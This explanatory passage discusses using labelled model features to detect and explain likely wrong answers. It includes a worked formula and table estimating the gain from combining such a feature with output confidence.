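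Unlike a probe's single "probably wrong" score, a feature's label can give a reason for the likely error, which the system can use to choose a response. If a feature reliably detects unfamiliar names, the system can search for the name. If it detects that a fact is missing from a document, the system can ask the user for another document.

Labels can also help developers spot a bad gate before anyone uses it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 55 features to alter, all of which had passed the numerical tests for artefacts, but 26 still had a tag marking a possible link to a format or subject. A developer can use such a tag to decide which questions to test next, though it doesn't prove that the feature is unreliable.

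A feature might be most useful alongside output confidence. Patel and colleagues suggest combining their features with existing methods, but did not test this. The benefit depends on how much the two signals overlap. If they separate right from wrong answers by $d_1$ and $d_2$ standard deviations, and have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the best weighted sum separates them by

$$d_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

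The table applies this to a feature with an AUROC of 0.73 and an output confidence score with an AUROC of 0.80. It again assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

| Correlation between the two signals | Combined AUROC | Right answers withheld when catching half the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 82 |
| 0.73 | 0.80 | 94 |

Compared with using output confidence alone, adding the feature would save 38 right answers with no correlation, 12 at a correlation of 0.4, and none at 0.73.
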